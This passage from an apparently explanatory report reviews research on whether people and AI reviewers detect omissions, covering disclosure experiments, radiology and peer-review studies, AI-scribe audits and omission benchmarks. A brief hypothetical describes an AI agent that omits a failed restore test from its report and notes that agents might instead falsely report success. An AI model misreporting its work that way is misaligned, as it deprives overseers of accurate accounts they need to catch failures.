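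Not all buyers have to be this naive. Suppose a share n of them guess 3 and the rest assume the worst and guess 1. The average guess about a silent seller is then 3n + (1 − n) = 1 + 2n, which is above 2 whenever n is more than half. Grade 2 sellers then do better by staying silent, and the sceptical buyers are wrong too, because the silent sellers now have an average grade of at least 1.5. Assuming the worst is therefore correct only if enough other buyers do the same.

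In *Mind The (Information) Gap*, Sah and Read list several other conditions the argument needs. The author must have the information and be unable to misrepresent it credibly. Disclosure must be free, everyone must agree on what counts as good, and both sides must know the range of possible values. All of this must be common knowledge. Their example is a student who reports two As and a B but leaves out a fourth grade. Full unravelling implies that the fourth is an F. A more relaxed reader might assume she was asked for her three best grades, so the fourth is a B at most, or might forget the fourth course altogether. If official transcripts are expensive, her silence may only mean that she couldn't afford one.

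### What sellers and buyers do

Real sellers disclose more when they have good news, but they often stop well short of full disclosure. Sah and Read cite a study by Mathios (2000) of salad dressings when fat labels were voluntary. Almost all the low-fat dressings had labels listing their fat content, compared with 60% of medium-fat dressings and 20% of high-fat ones. They also describe research on film studios, which often don't show films to critics before release if they expect bad reviews. More people go to see these films at first than would have gone after a bad review.

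Laboratory games test the theory more cleanly than markets, which differ from it in many ways. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a simple game in which a sender can disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Senders were therefore mostly not making a mistake by staying silent, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback.

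In a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, sellers could reveal the quality of an asset before buyers bid on it. When a seller withheld it, buyers did not assume the worst at first, but after several rounds they did. A rater who compares AI-written plans and never hears how they turned out would presumably not learn to assume the worst about what a plan leaves out.

### How conspicuous the silence has to be

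Sah and Read studied how people react to gaps in doctors' online profiles. In their first experiment, 493 people saw four of a doctor's five patient ratings and estimated the fifth. The average estimate was 77.0 out of 100 when the profile stated that the researchers had removed the rating at random, and 75.9 when it stated that the doctor "did not provide" the rating, which was not a significant difference. The average fell clearly, to 70.4, only when the doctor had "refused to provide" the rating, although refusing to provide a rating and not providing it are the same act.

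The second experiment, with 1,104 people, measured how much a doctor could gain by leaving out a trustworthiness rating. Ratings for doctors in the region ran from 51 to 99. Some people saw a profile with a high, medium or low rating, and the rest saw a profile without one. Sah and Read then calculated the break-even rating, at which people would be equally willing to choose the doctor whether the rating was shown or left out. A doctor with a lower rating does better by leaving it out.

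| What the profile had in place of the rating | Break-even rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even a label | 86.6 |
| A label and an empty box | 83.4 |
| "Doctor did not provide" | 77.0 |
| "Doctor refused to provide" | 64.3 |

Even openly refusing to give a rating was better for a doctor than disclosing a very bad one. People's willingness to choose the doctor, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 49 when the doctor had refused and 35 when the rating was 52. The exact ratings at which disclosing and withholding would work equally well are uncertain, because they depend on a straight line fitted to the answers of only 126 people who saw a rating.

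An AI-written plan with no recovery step is usually like the first row, where readers would have had to count the ratings to notice that one was missing, and still wouldn't have known which. A template with a recovery box would make the plan more like the second row, but the empty box there made no significant difference to people's willingness to choose the doctor. The template might work better if it printed "no recovery step provided" when the box is empty.

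Asking people to think about why information was missing helped a little. In the third experiment, 709 people saw a doctor's profile without the patient satisfaction rating, which could range from one to five stars. Those who first considered why the rating was missing were less willing to choose a doctor who "did not provide" it (36 versus 42 out of 100), but no less willing to choose one who "declined" to provide it. Overall, 86% gave at least one explanation in which the doctor had left the rating out on purpose. Only one person suggested that the doctor probably had the worst rating.

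Some of this generosity may have been reasonable. On average, people thought the lowest rating the doctor would disclose was 3.24 stars. If doctors with one, two or three stars all stay silent, in equal numbers, a silent doctor has two stars on average. If one-star doctors are rare, the average is higher. People guessed about two and a half stars, which is generous by the standard of full unravelling but not far from what their own beliefs about doctors imply.

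People do sometimes assume the worst when silence is hard to miss. Students in Sah and Read's fourth experiment did so when they could compare the profiles of four doctors and the profile also made the silence highly conspicuous. John, Barasz and Norton found in 2016 that people also assumed the worst about someone who ticked "choose not to answer" when asked, for example, about cheating on a tax return.

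### Readers who know that something is missing

Some people in these experiments may not have realised that anything was withheld. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, ruled this out by telling participants the rule for what they would see. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, added some from the other side if there were fewer than three, and hid the rest. Participants had to answer questions about the rule correctly before they could start.

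In one round, the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. A participant who saw a 150 first and guessed "above" would see the first four numbers, which average 130. She would also know that the two hidden numbers were below 100, and that numbers below 100 are 70 on average. Counting each hidden number as 70 gives (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. The median answer was 120, halfway between 110 and 130. In a control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, the median was 110.

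The halfway figure is a little misleading because few people consistently made a partial adjustment. Enke classified participants by the method that best fitted their answers, and about 60% either took full account of the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. Almost 80% gave the right answer when Enke asked directly for the average of numbers above or below 100, so the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. Many people seem never to have thought about the hidden numbers while making their estimate.

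Two further results support this explanation. A one-line hint to pay attention to the hidden numbers as well reduced average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3, on a scale from 0 (full allowance for them) to 1 (none). People also neglected the hidden numbers more when Enke made the visible ones harder to average, even though every hidden number in the rounds analysed had to be a 70. A reviewer busy checking table names and copying times may likewise have less attention left for what the plan omits.

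Feedback helped the receivers in Jin and colleagues' game, but feedback on six earlier rounds did not help Enke's participants. This may be because Enke's participants learned the true average and what they would have earned, but not the hidden numbers. A hospital would be giving its reviewer the same sort of feedback if it told her only that a migration went badly.

A one-sided argument is a more familiar case. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short legal cases, such as one in which a union representative sued a drugstore chain for false arrest. Students read the background and usually one side's arguments, then predicted how many of 20 jurors had favoured the plaintiff. They knew the jurors had read both sides. The arguments added no facts to the background, so the other side's reply was fairly easy to work out. A later experiment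 used videos of actors playing the lawyers.

| Arguments seen | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, written cases | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, videos |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 7.7 |

Students who had seen one side leaned towards it, especially after watching the videos. They were also slightly more confident. When asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes, they gave one about 0.7 votes narrower than students who had seen both sides. The difference is small, but their ranges should have been wider, because they had an extra reason to be unsure. They were no more accurate than students who had seen both sides. In the written cases, students who had read only the plaintiff's side made larger errors than those who had read both, while those who had read only the defendant's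 side were about as accurate.

Asking students about the side they hadn't read reduced the bias by more than half. Before predicting the votes, some students rated whether the unseen arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap in predicted votes between those who had read the plaintiff's side and those who had read the defendant's fell from 7.1 to 2.7. On average, students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so the bias seems to have come mainly from not thinking about them.

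However, a similar question did not help in Sah and Read's second experiment, where estimating the missing rating first made people no less willing to choose the doctor. Such questions may help more when people can work out the missing information themselves. The students could imagine a lawyer's reply from the facts of the case, and Enke's participants could calculate the hidden numbers, but a patient has little basis for estimating a stranger's trustworthiness. If so, asking "what might this plan leave out?" should help a database engineer more than a hospital manager.

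### Omissions that nobody intended

An AI model can leave a recovery step out of the hospital's plan without trying to hide it. Sah and Read compare two ways ink could end up on a job application. If the reader spills it by accident, the covered passage is no more likely to be bad than good. If the applicant spills it just before the reader reaches that passage, the reader should be suspicious. A plan cut off by a length limit is like the accidental spill. In other cases the model may not have produced a recovery step at all, so the plan is faulty and the reviewer has no hidden fact to infer.

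Readers seem to overlook missing information even when no author had a motive for leaving it out. In another version of Enke's experiment, the computer hid numbers at random, and people neglected them about as much as when it hid them selectively. The hint and the question about the unseen side could therefore be useful for AI output whether or not there was a motive for the omission.

The unravelling argument is harder to apply to a plan with a forgotten step. It assumes that the author knows the missing fact and the reader knows that the fact exists, and often neither is true. It also assumes that authors respond to sceptical readers. A seller who loses customers by staying silent has a reason to disclose more next time, but one reviewer's suspicion won't change a model's next plan unless it reaches the model through instructions or training.

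Suppose an AI agent tests whether a hospital can restore its old system, and the test fails. The agent reports that the records were copied successfully but doesn't mention the test. The result is in the agent's logs, so a reviewer who knows that the agent ran the test has good reason to be suspicious of the omission and should ask for the result.

Even here, the argument doesn't fully apply, because it assumes that sellers can't lie about their grade, whereas an agent could falsely report that the test succeeded. If reviewers reject every report with a gap, agents may replace some omissions with false statements. Reviewers could at least check those statements against the logs, which is easier than thinking of a test that the report never mentions.

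## How often expert reviewers catch omissions in real documents

Most people in the experiments so far were students or members of the public, and they judged cards, cars and strangers, so the results may be a poor guide to professional review. The best evidence would come from trained people reviewing realistic documents in which researchers had planted both errors and omissions, but only a little evidence of this kind exists.

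### The missing collarbone

The best-known example comes from radiology. Potchen (2000), in *Measuring performance in chest radiography*, compared physicians by giving 162 participants the same 60 chest X-rays. One X-ray from Potchen's work became famous because the patient had no left collarbone. By the usual account, about 60% of radiologists failed to report the missing bone when they read the X-ray as part of a routine check-up, but more than 80% reported it when they believed the X-rays came from a search for cancer. These percentages are mostly quoted second-hand, so they are best treated as approximate.

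If the story is roughly right, the radiologists can't have overlooked the missing collarbone through ignorance. Every radiologist knows that people have two collarbones, and the other one was in the same picture for comparison. Whether they noticed seems to have depended on what they were asked to look for. Cancer can spread to bone, so someone looking for it has a reason to inspect each bone, whereas someone doing a routine check may concentrate on the heart and lungs.

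However, the collarbone result doesn't show that radiologists miss absences more often than other abnormalities. They also miss many things that are present. In older tests by the radiologist Leo Garland, experienced readers missed 30% of chest X-rays that showed disease, and reported disease in 2% of those that did not. The 60% miss rate for the collarbone can't be compared directly with that 30%, because the two figures come from different readers and different images. A missing collarbone is also rarely urgent, so some radiologists may have noticed it and not thought it worth reporting. A fair test would need to show the same readers an equally large and harmless addition, such as an extra rib.

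### Manuscripts with planted flaws

Medical journals have run larger tests. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues sent reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses, and the reviewers commented on about two of them on average. In a similar test that Sara Schroter and colleagues reported in 2008, reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors in each of three papers. Reviewers in both tests therefore caught roughly a quarter to a third of the flaws on average.

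These averages pool omissions with wrong statements, so they don't show which kind reviewers miss more. The flaw Schroter's reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which was described in the text. That fits the idea that wrong statements are easier to catch than omissions, but it is a single flaw, and reviewers of clinical trials learn to check how patients are assigned before almost anything else.

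It would also be hard to sort such flaws into commission errors and omissions afterwards. A paper that describes a biased method contains a commission error, and one that never mentions its method contains an omission. But if a paper draws a firm conclusion from weak data, a reviewer could say either that the conclusion is wrong or that it lacks a caveat. Many faults in reasoning can be described either way, so researchers who want to compare the two kinds have to plant flaws that clearly belong to one or the other.

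### What is wrong with AI-written clinical notes

Audits of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, give a better idea of how common each kind of flaw is. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) brings together several earlier audits. Biro and colleagues found that omissions made up 54% of the errors from one commercial product and 83% of those from another. The share was 76% across five products in the audit by Anderson and colleagues, and 86% when Kernberg and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts.

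Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, also looked at how much the errors mattered. They played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven AI scribes and compared the scribes' notes with checked transcripts. Four doctors then rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). The last column gives the share of errors with an average rating of at least 4.

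| Kind of error | Share of all errors | Share of that kind rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Factual inaccuracy | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Hallucination | 7.8% | 18.8% |

Omissions were typically much less serious than wrong statements, but there were so many that they accounted for 60% of the severe errors.

The share of errors that are omissions depends heavily on who is counting. In their own audit of 565 notes from three products, Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up only 23.1% of verified errors. They used two AI models as sceptics, telling them to reject any suspected error they defensibly could. When the main sceptic was given lenient instructions for a sample of the same suspected errors, the share it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The strict instructions probably discarded real omissions along with trivial ones. A physician examined nine suspected errors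 that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all nine to be genuine.

The results are closer together if we count notes with omissions instead of counting errors. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, doctors assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. The range of 54% to 86% therefore fairly summarizes the human audits, but it isn't a fixed property of AI notes.

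Clinicians' notes also leave out many facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI models compare 53 clinicians' notes with the transcripts of the consultations. Missing facts made up 56% of the 1,030 discrepancies. Many of these may have been sensible choices, since a good note is shorter than the conversation. An auditor who treats the transcript as the standard will count some of those choices as omissions, whoever wrote the note.

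These audits don't show that doctors are especially bad at catching omissions. Suppose AI notes contain 84 omissions and 16 wrong statements, the proportions that Draper and colleagues found. If doctors catch a third of each kind, 56 omissions and about 11 wrong statements will remain, so omissions will still make up 84% of the remaining errors. To find out whether reviewers are more likely to miss omissions, researchers have to compare the catch rates for omissions and wrong statements.

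The audits show that people can find many omissions under the right conditions. Draper and colleagues searched a complete transcript of each consultation for anything missing from the note. A doctor signing a note at the end of a consultation has only her memory to check it against, and she has several more patients to see.

### Twenty doctors and eighteen draft replies

Many writers on AI notes expect omissions to be harder to catch than other errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, suggests that omissions may be particularly difficult because the reviewer has to notice what is absent rather than correct what is present. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition errors are often misheard words, which a reader can see on the page, so this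 success may not carry over to omitted sentences.

The main evidence on the other side comes from a different study by Biro and colleagues, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinics each received 18 messages from fictitious patients, with AI-drafted replies that they could edit before "sending". Four of the 18 drafts contained a planted flaw, and the researchers checked whether each doctor's edits had removed it.

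Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four flaws. It calls only the last an omission, but the third seems to be one too.

| Flaw in the draft | Likely kind |
|---|---|
| A typing error in the name of a medicine | Commission error |
| Out-of-date advice about Covid-19 vaccination | Commission error |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Omission |
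| Advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes | Omission, with a wrong explanation |

Only one of the 20 doctors caught all four flaws. At least 13 missed each flaw, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, so about 13 doctors must have missed each of the other three flaws. Under the table's classification, the doctors caught about 30% of the omissions (12 of 40 chances) and about 35% of the commission errors (14 of 40).

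Fox and colleagues, whose own study tests AI reviewers, conclude from these results that people miss omissions "but not selectively". They call the comparison only indicative, because the task and documents differed from theirs. That caution is justified, and the study itself contains further reasons for it.

The simplest explanation is that the study was small. If we treat the 80 chances to catch an error as independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two catch rates is about plus or minus 20 percentage points. If doctors in general caught 40% of commission errors and only 20% of omissions, a study of this size would fail to find a significant difference about half the time. The similar catch rates are therefore weak evidence that there is no difference.

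Recruiting more doctors would not solve the problem, because there were only two flaws of each kind. With 2,000 doctors, Biro and colleagues would know precisely how often doctors miss these four flaws, but hardly any more about omissions and commission errors in general. If the draft with the typing error had instead recommended ten times the correct dose, many more doctors might have caught it, and the study might have been evidence that people do miss omissions more often than commission errors.

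The ketoacidosis draft doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it left out the urgent advice and also treated a medical emergency as a stomach bug. A doctor who recognised the child's symptoms could have spotted and corrected that error without thinking about what was missing. In real plans and reports, a serious omission may not come with a false statement that draws attention to it.

The doctors may also have been reading too quickly for a difference to show. Medical Economics reports that 90% of them trusted the AI model's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Between 35% and 45% of them sent each flawed draft unedited. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

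Low vigilance shrinks the measured difference between catch rates for commission errors and omissions. If a doctor reads only 40% of drafts closely, catching 90% of commission errors and 70% of omissions in those drafts and nothing in the rest, her overall catch rates will be 36% and 28%. The gap falls from 20 points to 8, which this study would have almost no chance of detecting.

Some doctors edited a draft but left the flaw in. For each flawed draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed the flaw, but only seven to nine sent the draft unedited, so between four and eight must have changed something else. They may have improved the tone or added a greeting. An edited draft therefore does not reliably show that the reviewer has checked what it says, let alone what it leaves out.

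### Reviewers who were looking for gaps

Other studies measured how well clinicians catch omissions when that is their task. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to review AI summaries of consultations and hospital records. The clinicians had the full source and highlighted any important content the summary lacked. They completed 75 reviews, 38 unaided and 37 with software that marked passages the summary might have missed.

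Without the software, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. When they used it, their highlights and the software's marks together covered 79.0%, and reviews took no longer, at about 11 minutes each. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3%. The software's marks may have prompted them to look for other gaps, but the rise from 50.4% to 60.3% was not statistically significant.

The three reviewers were trained, had a reference, and knew they were looking for omissions, but they still missed half of them. This is less bad than it sounds, because some of the missed omissions were probably sentences that the reviewers had read and thought unimportant. An AI model had labelled which missing sentences counted as omissions, using a human-written summary as a guide, and clinicians do not fully agree with its labels or with each other. When two clinicians labelled omissions independently,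 their agreement was 0.72 for consultations and 0.85 for hospital records, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

The number of omissions also matters. In the full collection of hospital records, the average source had about 115 sentences, and the AI model counted 48.6% of them as important and missing from the summary. That is about 56 omissions per document, compared with about six for a consultation. A reviewer can't highlight 56 sentences thoughtfully in 11 minutes, and restoring them all would defeat the purpose of a summary. The catch rate for one missing recovery step could be much higher or lower than a rate averaged over dozens of omissions.

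Radiologists did slightly better with omissions that were easier to detect. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, tested readers on written reports. According to Fox and colleagues, the 12 readers caught 61.8% of omissions on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. The omissions were missing words that a reader could detect from the report alone, as in "no evidence of in the left lung". It is harder to notice that a report never mentions the left lung, because the text still reads normally.

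The best reader caught more than twice as many omissions as the worst, although all of them read the same sort of report. In a study with only two or three readers, a difference in how often they caught omissions and wrong statements could easily be due to which readers took part.

For wrong statements, the closest comparison is MEDEC, a collection of short clinical texts that are either correct or contain a single wrong statement. Fox and colleagues report that two physicians judged whether a text was flawed with an accuracy of 69% and 81%. Accuracy also counts sound texts that a reviewer correctly leaves alone, so it isn't a catch rate, but a rough conversion is possible. If half of the texts are flawed, then

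catch rate = 2 × accuracy − 1 + false-alarm rate

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the two MEDEC physicians would have caught 48% and 72% of the wrong statements, which is in the same range as the catch rates for omissions in the studies of Bedi and Shen. This mildly supports the view that experts catch wrong statements and omissions about equally well. But the MEDEC physicians had no source to check against, whereas the clinicians in *CARE* had the full record. If reviewers need the whole source to catch omissions as often as they catch wrong statements without one, omissions are harder to catch.

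Of the studies whose published figures Fox and colleagues collect, only Biro's message study tested the same reviewers on both omissions and wrong statements. The dispute about whether experts overlook omissions selectively therefore depends mostly on four draft replies from that study. There is good evidence that trained reviewers miss many omissions, but only weak evidence on whether they miss more omissions than other kinds of error.

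### A list in the head, or an obvious hole

Experts may carry a mental list of what ought to be there, which could explain why doctors catch the two kinds about equally when people in laboratories are usually worse with absences. A doctor knows that a reply about a possible blood clot should tell the patient to get help quickly, just as an engineer knows that a migration needs a way to reverse it. Experts with such a list can look for gaps by checking for each item, which is much more like checking statements. The results from the mechanics who judged the pruned fault tree partly support this idea, since they allowed for missing causes better than students did, though still not enough.

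But the doctors caught only about 30% of the omissions, even though a list should have helped them. The radiologists' failure to notice the missing collarbone is even harder to explain, because normal anatomy must be on any radiologist's list. Experts can apparently know that an item belongs and still not check for it. Telling radiologists to look for cancer may have helped because it made them go through a part of their list that they would otherwise have skipped.

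The other possibility is that researchers plant unusually obvious omissions. They need flaws that other experts will agree are flaws, so they tend to choose dramatic ones, such as a missed emergency in a child. Most real omissions are less dramatic, and only about one in 20 of those in the audit by Draper and colleagues was severe. The commission errors in the message study were also rather hard to spot. A typing error in a medicine's name is easy to read past, and out-of-date vaccination advice looks wrong only to someone who remembers the current guidance. If Biro's doctors were given obvious omissions and subtle commission errors, similar catch rates might hide a real difference in how easily people notice the two kinds of flaw.

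How conspicuous the flaw was to the 20 doctors, 15 of whom missed it, depended on how they approached the task. The danger would have been obvious to a doctor who read the patient's message first and worked out what might be wrong with the child, while a doctor who started from the draft would have found a calm and plausible reply. The results don't show how many doctors did which, but the high level of trust in the drafts suggests that many relied on the AI model's interpretation of the message.

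Conspicuous omissions seem to explain the message study better than a mental list does, mainly because doctors checking against such a list should have caught a much larger share of the omissions than they did. Both explanations can be partly true, though, because an omission is conspicuous only to someone who knows what should be there.

Researchers could test these explanations by giving reviewers a hospital's migration plan with one of two flaws. One version would leave out the recovery step, and the other would include it but rely on a backup that an earlier step deletes. Either flaw would leave the hospital unable to restore its old system. Each reviewer would see only one version, and some would see a sound plan, to measure false alarms. If catching omissions depends on having a mental list of what a plan should contain, database engineers should catch both flaws about equally often,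 while hospital managers should catch the missing step less often than the deleted backup. If earlier results depended on conspicuous omissions, even engineers should catch omissions less often than errors when the missing items are less conspicuous, such as a step for telling the pharmacy that the move is finished.

Such a study would have to be much larger than the ones so far. Researchers would need about 350 judgements of each kind of flaw, spread over many different plans, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 30% and 40%. The message study had 40 judgements of each kind, from two flaws.

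## Whether AI reviewers notice omissions

Raters increasingly work with AI reviewers, which can read a 200-page report in seconds. When simply asked what is wrong with a document, these reviewers are usually much better at finding wrong statements than omissions, so it still matters how well people review unaided. AI reviewers find omissions better when given a list of items to check for, but the result then depends a lot on who writes the list.

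### Finding deleted lines

An early test, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), simplified the task by giving 14 language models both an original document and a copy that lacked about a tenth of its lines. The models had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. For example, if the original ran 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy ran 117, 125, 129, the correct answer was 121. A short program could solve every case by comparing the two versions line by line.

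The score, called F1, combines precision (P), the share of the listed lines that really were missing, with recall (R), the share of the missing lines that the model listed:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that simply listed the whole original would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.1, for an F1 of about 18%.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
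| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, in a 2026 rerun | 98.6% | 100% | 23.4% or 44.7% |

The last row comes from *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026), which used the benchmark to study whether AI agents can reproduce published experiments. An agent wrote new code to run the test, but Claude 4 Sonnet still had to find the missing lines by comparing the two texts in its prompt. It found nearly all of them in the poems and number sequences, but on code changes it scored 23.4% with one set of prompts and 44.7% with another. Claude 4 Sonnet is no longer current, and a model that can run programs could avoid the difficulty by writing a program to compare the texts.

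The 2025 models detected insertions much more reliably than deletions. When Fu and colleagues added lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, three models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code changes. With deletions, the same three scored between 30% and 74% on the poems and between 29% and 36% on the code. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A Harry Potter line is out of place in an old poem, and even more so in computer code, so a model could find it without comparing the two versions. The deleted lines were ordinary. Uchino and Hakoda raised a similar objection to experiments with pictures.

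Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which most language models relate one part of a text to another. At each position in the text, the model forms a query and compares it with a key from each earlier position, then draws most of its information from the positions whose keys match best. A line inserted into the copy has keys that a query can match, but a line deleted from the copy leaves no keys at the gap.

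To test this idea, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, but less. These gains fit the attention explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the markers also showed where the gaps were and how many there were, which would help any reader, including a person. Claude 4 Sonnet's near-perfect scores on poems and numbers also suggest that attention is at most an obstacle, not a fixed limit.

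Models scored worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. This less prominent result may matter more to someone reviewing a plan with one missing step. The lower scores are partly due to how F1 is calculated, since a few wrongly listed lines lower precision more when there are few right ones. Fu and colleagues also suggest that a high rate of deletion removes several lines in a row, and a model can recite a continuous passage more easily than scattered lines. They warn that even a perfect score would not show that a model can handle omissions in general, because reviewers rarely have the original beside them.

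### Judging an item and listing a set

Without an original to compare against, a reviewer has to work out what belongs in the document. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of this task, judging whether a proposed item belongs in a set and listing the whole set. The difference matters because developers now have language models write answer keys, marking schemes and software tests, which they then use to score other models. If a key leaves out a right answer, models that give that answer are marked wrong.

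In the simplest experiment, models received 15 words and a rule, such as "the word must contain a double letter". They either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fitted the rule. In a third version, they wrote the rule as a short program, which a computer then applied to the words. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four sizes of the model Qwen2.5.

| Size (billions of parameters) | Judging each word | Listing the words | Writing the rule as a program |
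|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| 14 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 72 | 0.77 | 0.48 | Not tested |

The models could express the rule almost perfectly, so misunderstanding it can't explain the poor lists. The lists also had faults other than omissions. For example, some of the smallest model's lists contained many words that were not among the 15.

The gap was larger for software tests. The Qwen models were good at judging whether a program was correct, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90, but the tests they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. Most of the faulty tests made errors of commission, either expecting the wrong result or enforcing a requirement that nobody had asked for.

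Chen and colleagues discarded every set of tests that rejected a program they knew to be correct. This cut the share of other correct programs that the tests wrongly rejected from between 58% and 92% to about 5% or less. Most sets failed this check, but many became usable once the researchers replaced the wrong expected results with the correct program's output.

In the experiment closest to document review, Chen and colleagues asked models to correct answer keys. Each key listed the words with a certain meaning, according to the dictionary database WordNet. The researchers had added two wrong words to some keys, removed two right words from others and left the rest unchanged.

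| Reviewer | Planted extras caught | Planted omissions caught | Words added to each sound key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught extra words six to seven times as often as missing ones. The largest caught extras only 2.3 times as often, but it also added five or six words to each key that needed none, so the smaller gap may partly reflect a tendency to add words whether or not any were missing. Some of these additions may have been right, since WordNet leaves out some synonyms.

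The word lists with mechanical rules avoid that problem because the rules determine which words belong. On these lists, the more capable GPT-5.1 caught 94% of planted extras and 64% of planted omissions. These rates look much more balanced, but GPT-5.1 also removed words from 64% of sound keys and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for extras and 9 for omissions, and the 9 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.1 could see all 15 candidate words, so it didn't have to think of the missing ones.

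All of these results come from models that answered without reasoning first. When Chen and colleagues let the models reason on the word task, the gap between judging and listing fell from 0.26 to 0.01 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.08 to 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.8. A model that reasons can apply the rule to each word before it writes the list. Reasoning helped less reliably with writing software tests. It reduced Opus's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not help GPT-5.1.

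The results seem to differ because the word task, unlike the software tests, has a short rule. There is also no short rule for everything a hospital's migration plan should contain, so an AI reviewer that reasons may still leave items off its list. Asking the same model again may not be enough. When Chen and colleagues pooled one model's ten attempts at a set, the pool contained at most 55% of the right items, along with many wrong ones that the model could not reliably filter out.

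### Why a reviewer can't prove that nothing is missing

Chen and colleagues also argue that even a perfect judge would face part of the difficulty. Suppose a reviewer can always tell whether an item she names belongs in the hospital's plan. The plan has 12 steps, so she can find every step that should not be there by making 12 checks.

Suppose the plan either needs only its 12 steps or also needs a thirteenth, a way to restore the old system. Any question she asks about any other item has the same answer in both cases, so she can't tell which case she is in until she thinks of the recovery step herself, which the plan's author failed to do.

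The argument applies to both people and machines, but only when the reviewer can't check every candidate and has no independent sign of completeness. A reviewer given 15 words and a rule could check all 15. If the items on an invoice add up to less than its total, an item must be missing, even if nobody can tell which, but plans rarely come with anything like a total.

Even where the argument applies, it shows only that a reviewer can't be certain nothing is missing, and she may still notice many omissions. If 50 items accounted for 95% of the steps that migration plans wrongly leave out, a reviewer who checked for all 50 would catch most omissions. The argument also doesn't explain why a particular AI reviewer misses so many omissions, because it doesn't establish how many possible omissions the reviewer can think of.

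If each round of review only checks what is already in a document, the extras gradually disappear and the faults that remain are mostly omissions. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that produced 43,227 school test questions. Its AI models reviewed their own answer keys, and over successive rounds extras fell while omissions rose. An automated evaluator eventually attributed 316 failures to right answers missing from a key and 33 to wrong answers in one. But when the evaluator graded failed questions of this type again, it repeated its verdict only 25% of the time, so the ratio of about ten to one is very uncertain.

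### Checking clinical notes against a transcript

For a more realistic test, reported in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes. In 298 pairs, one note omitted a fact from the consultation that the other included. In the other 202, one note contained an added or altered fact. AI reviewers scored one note at a time, with the transcript to check it against, and the researchers calculated how often each reviewer scored the flawed note lower than the sound one. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

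The eight designs tested covered every combination of three choices. The AI reviewer checked accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score out of ten, and answered once or eight times. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

In practice, a reviewer sees only one note and must decide whether to flag it, with no sound version to compare it to. The results below are for two of the eight designs and for two methods that worked better.

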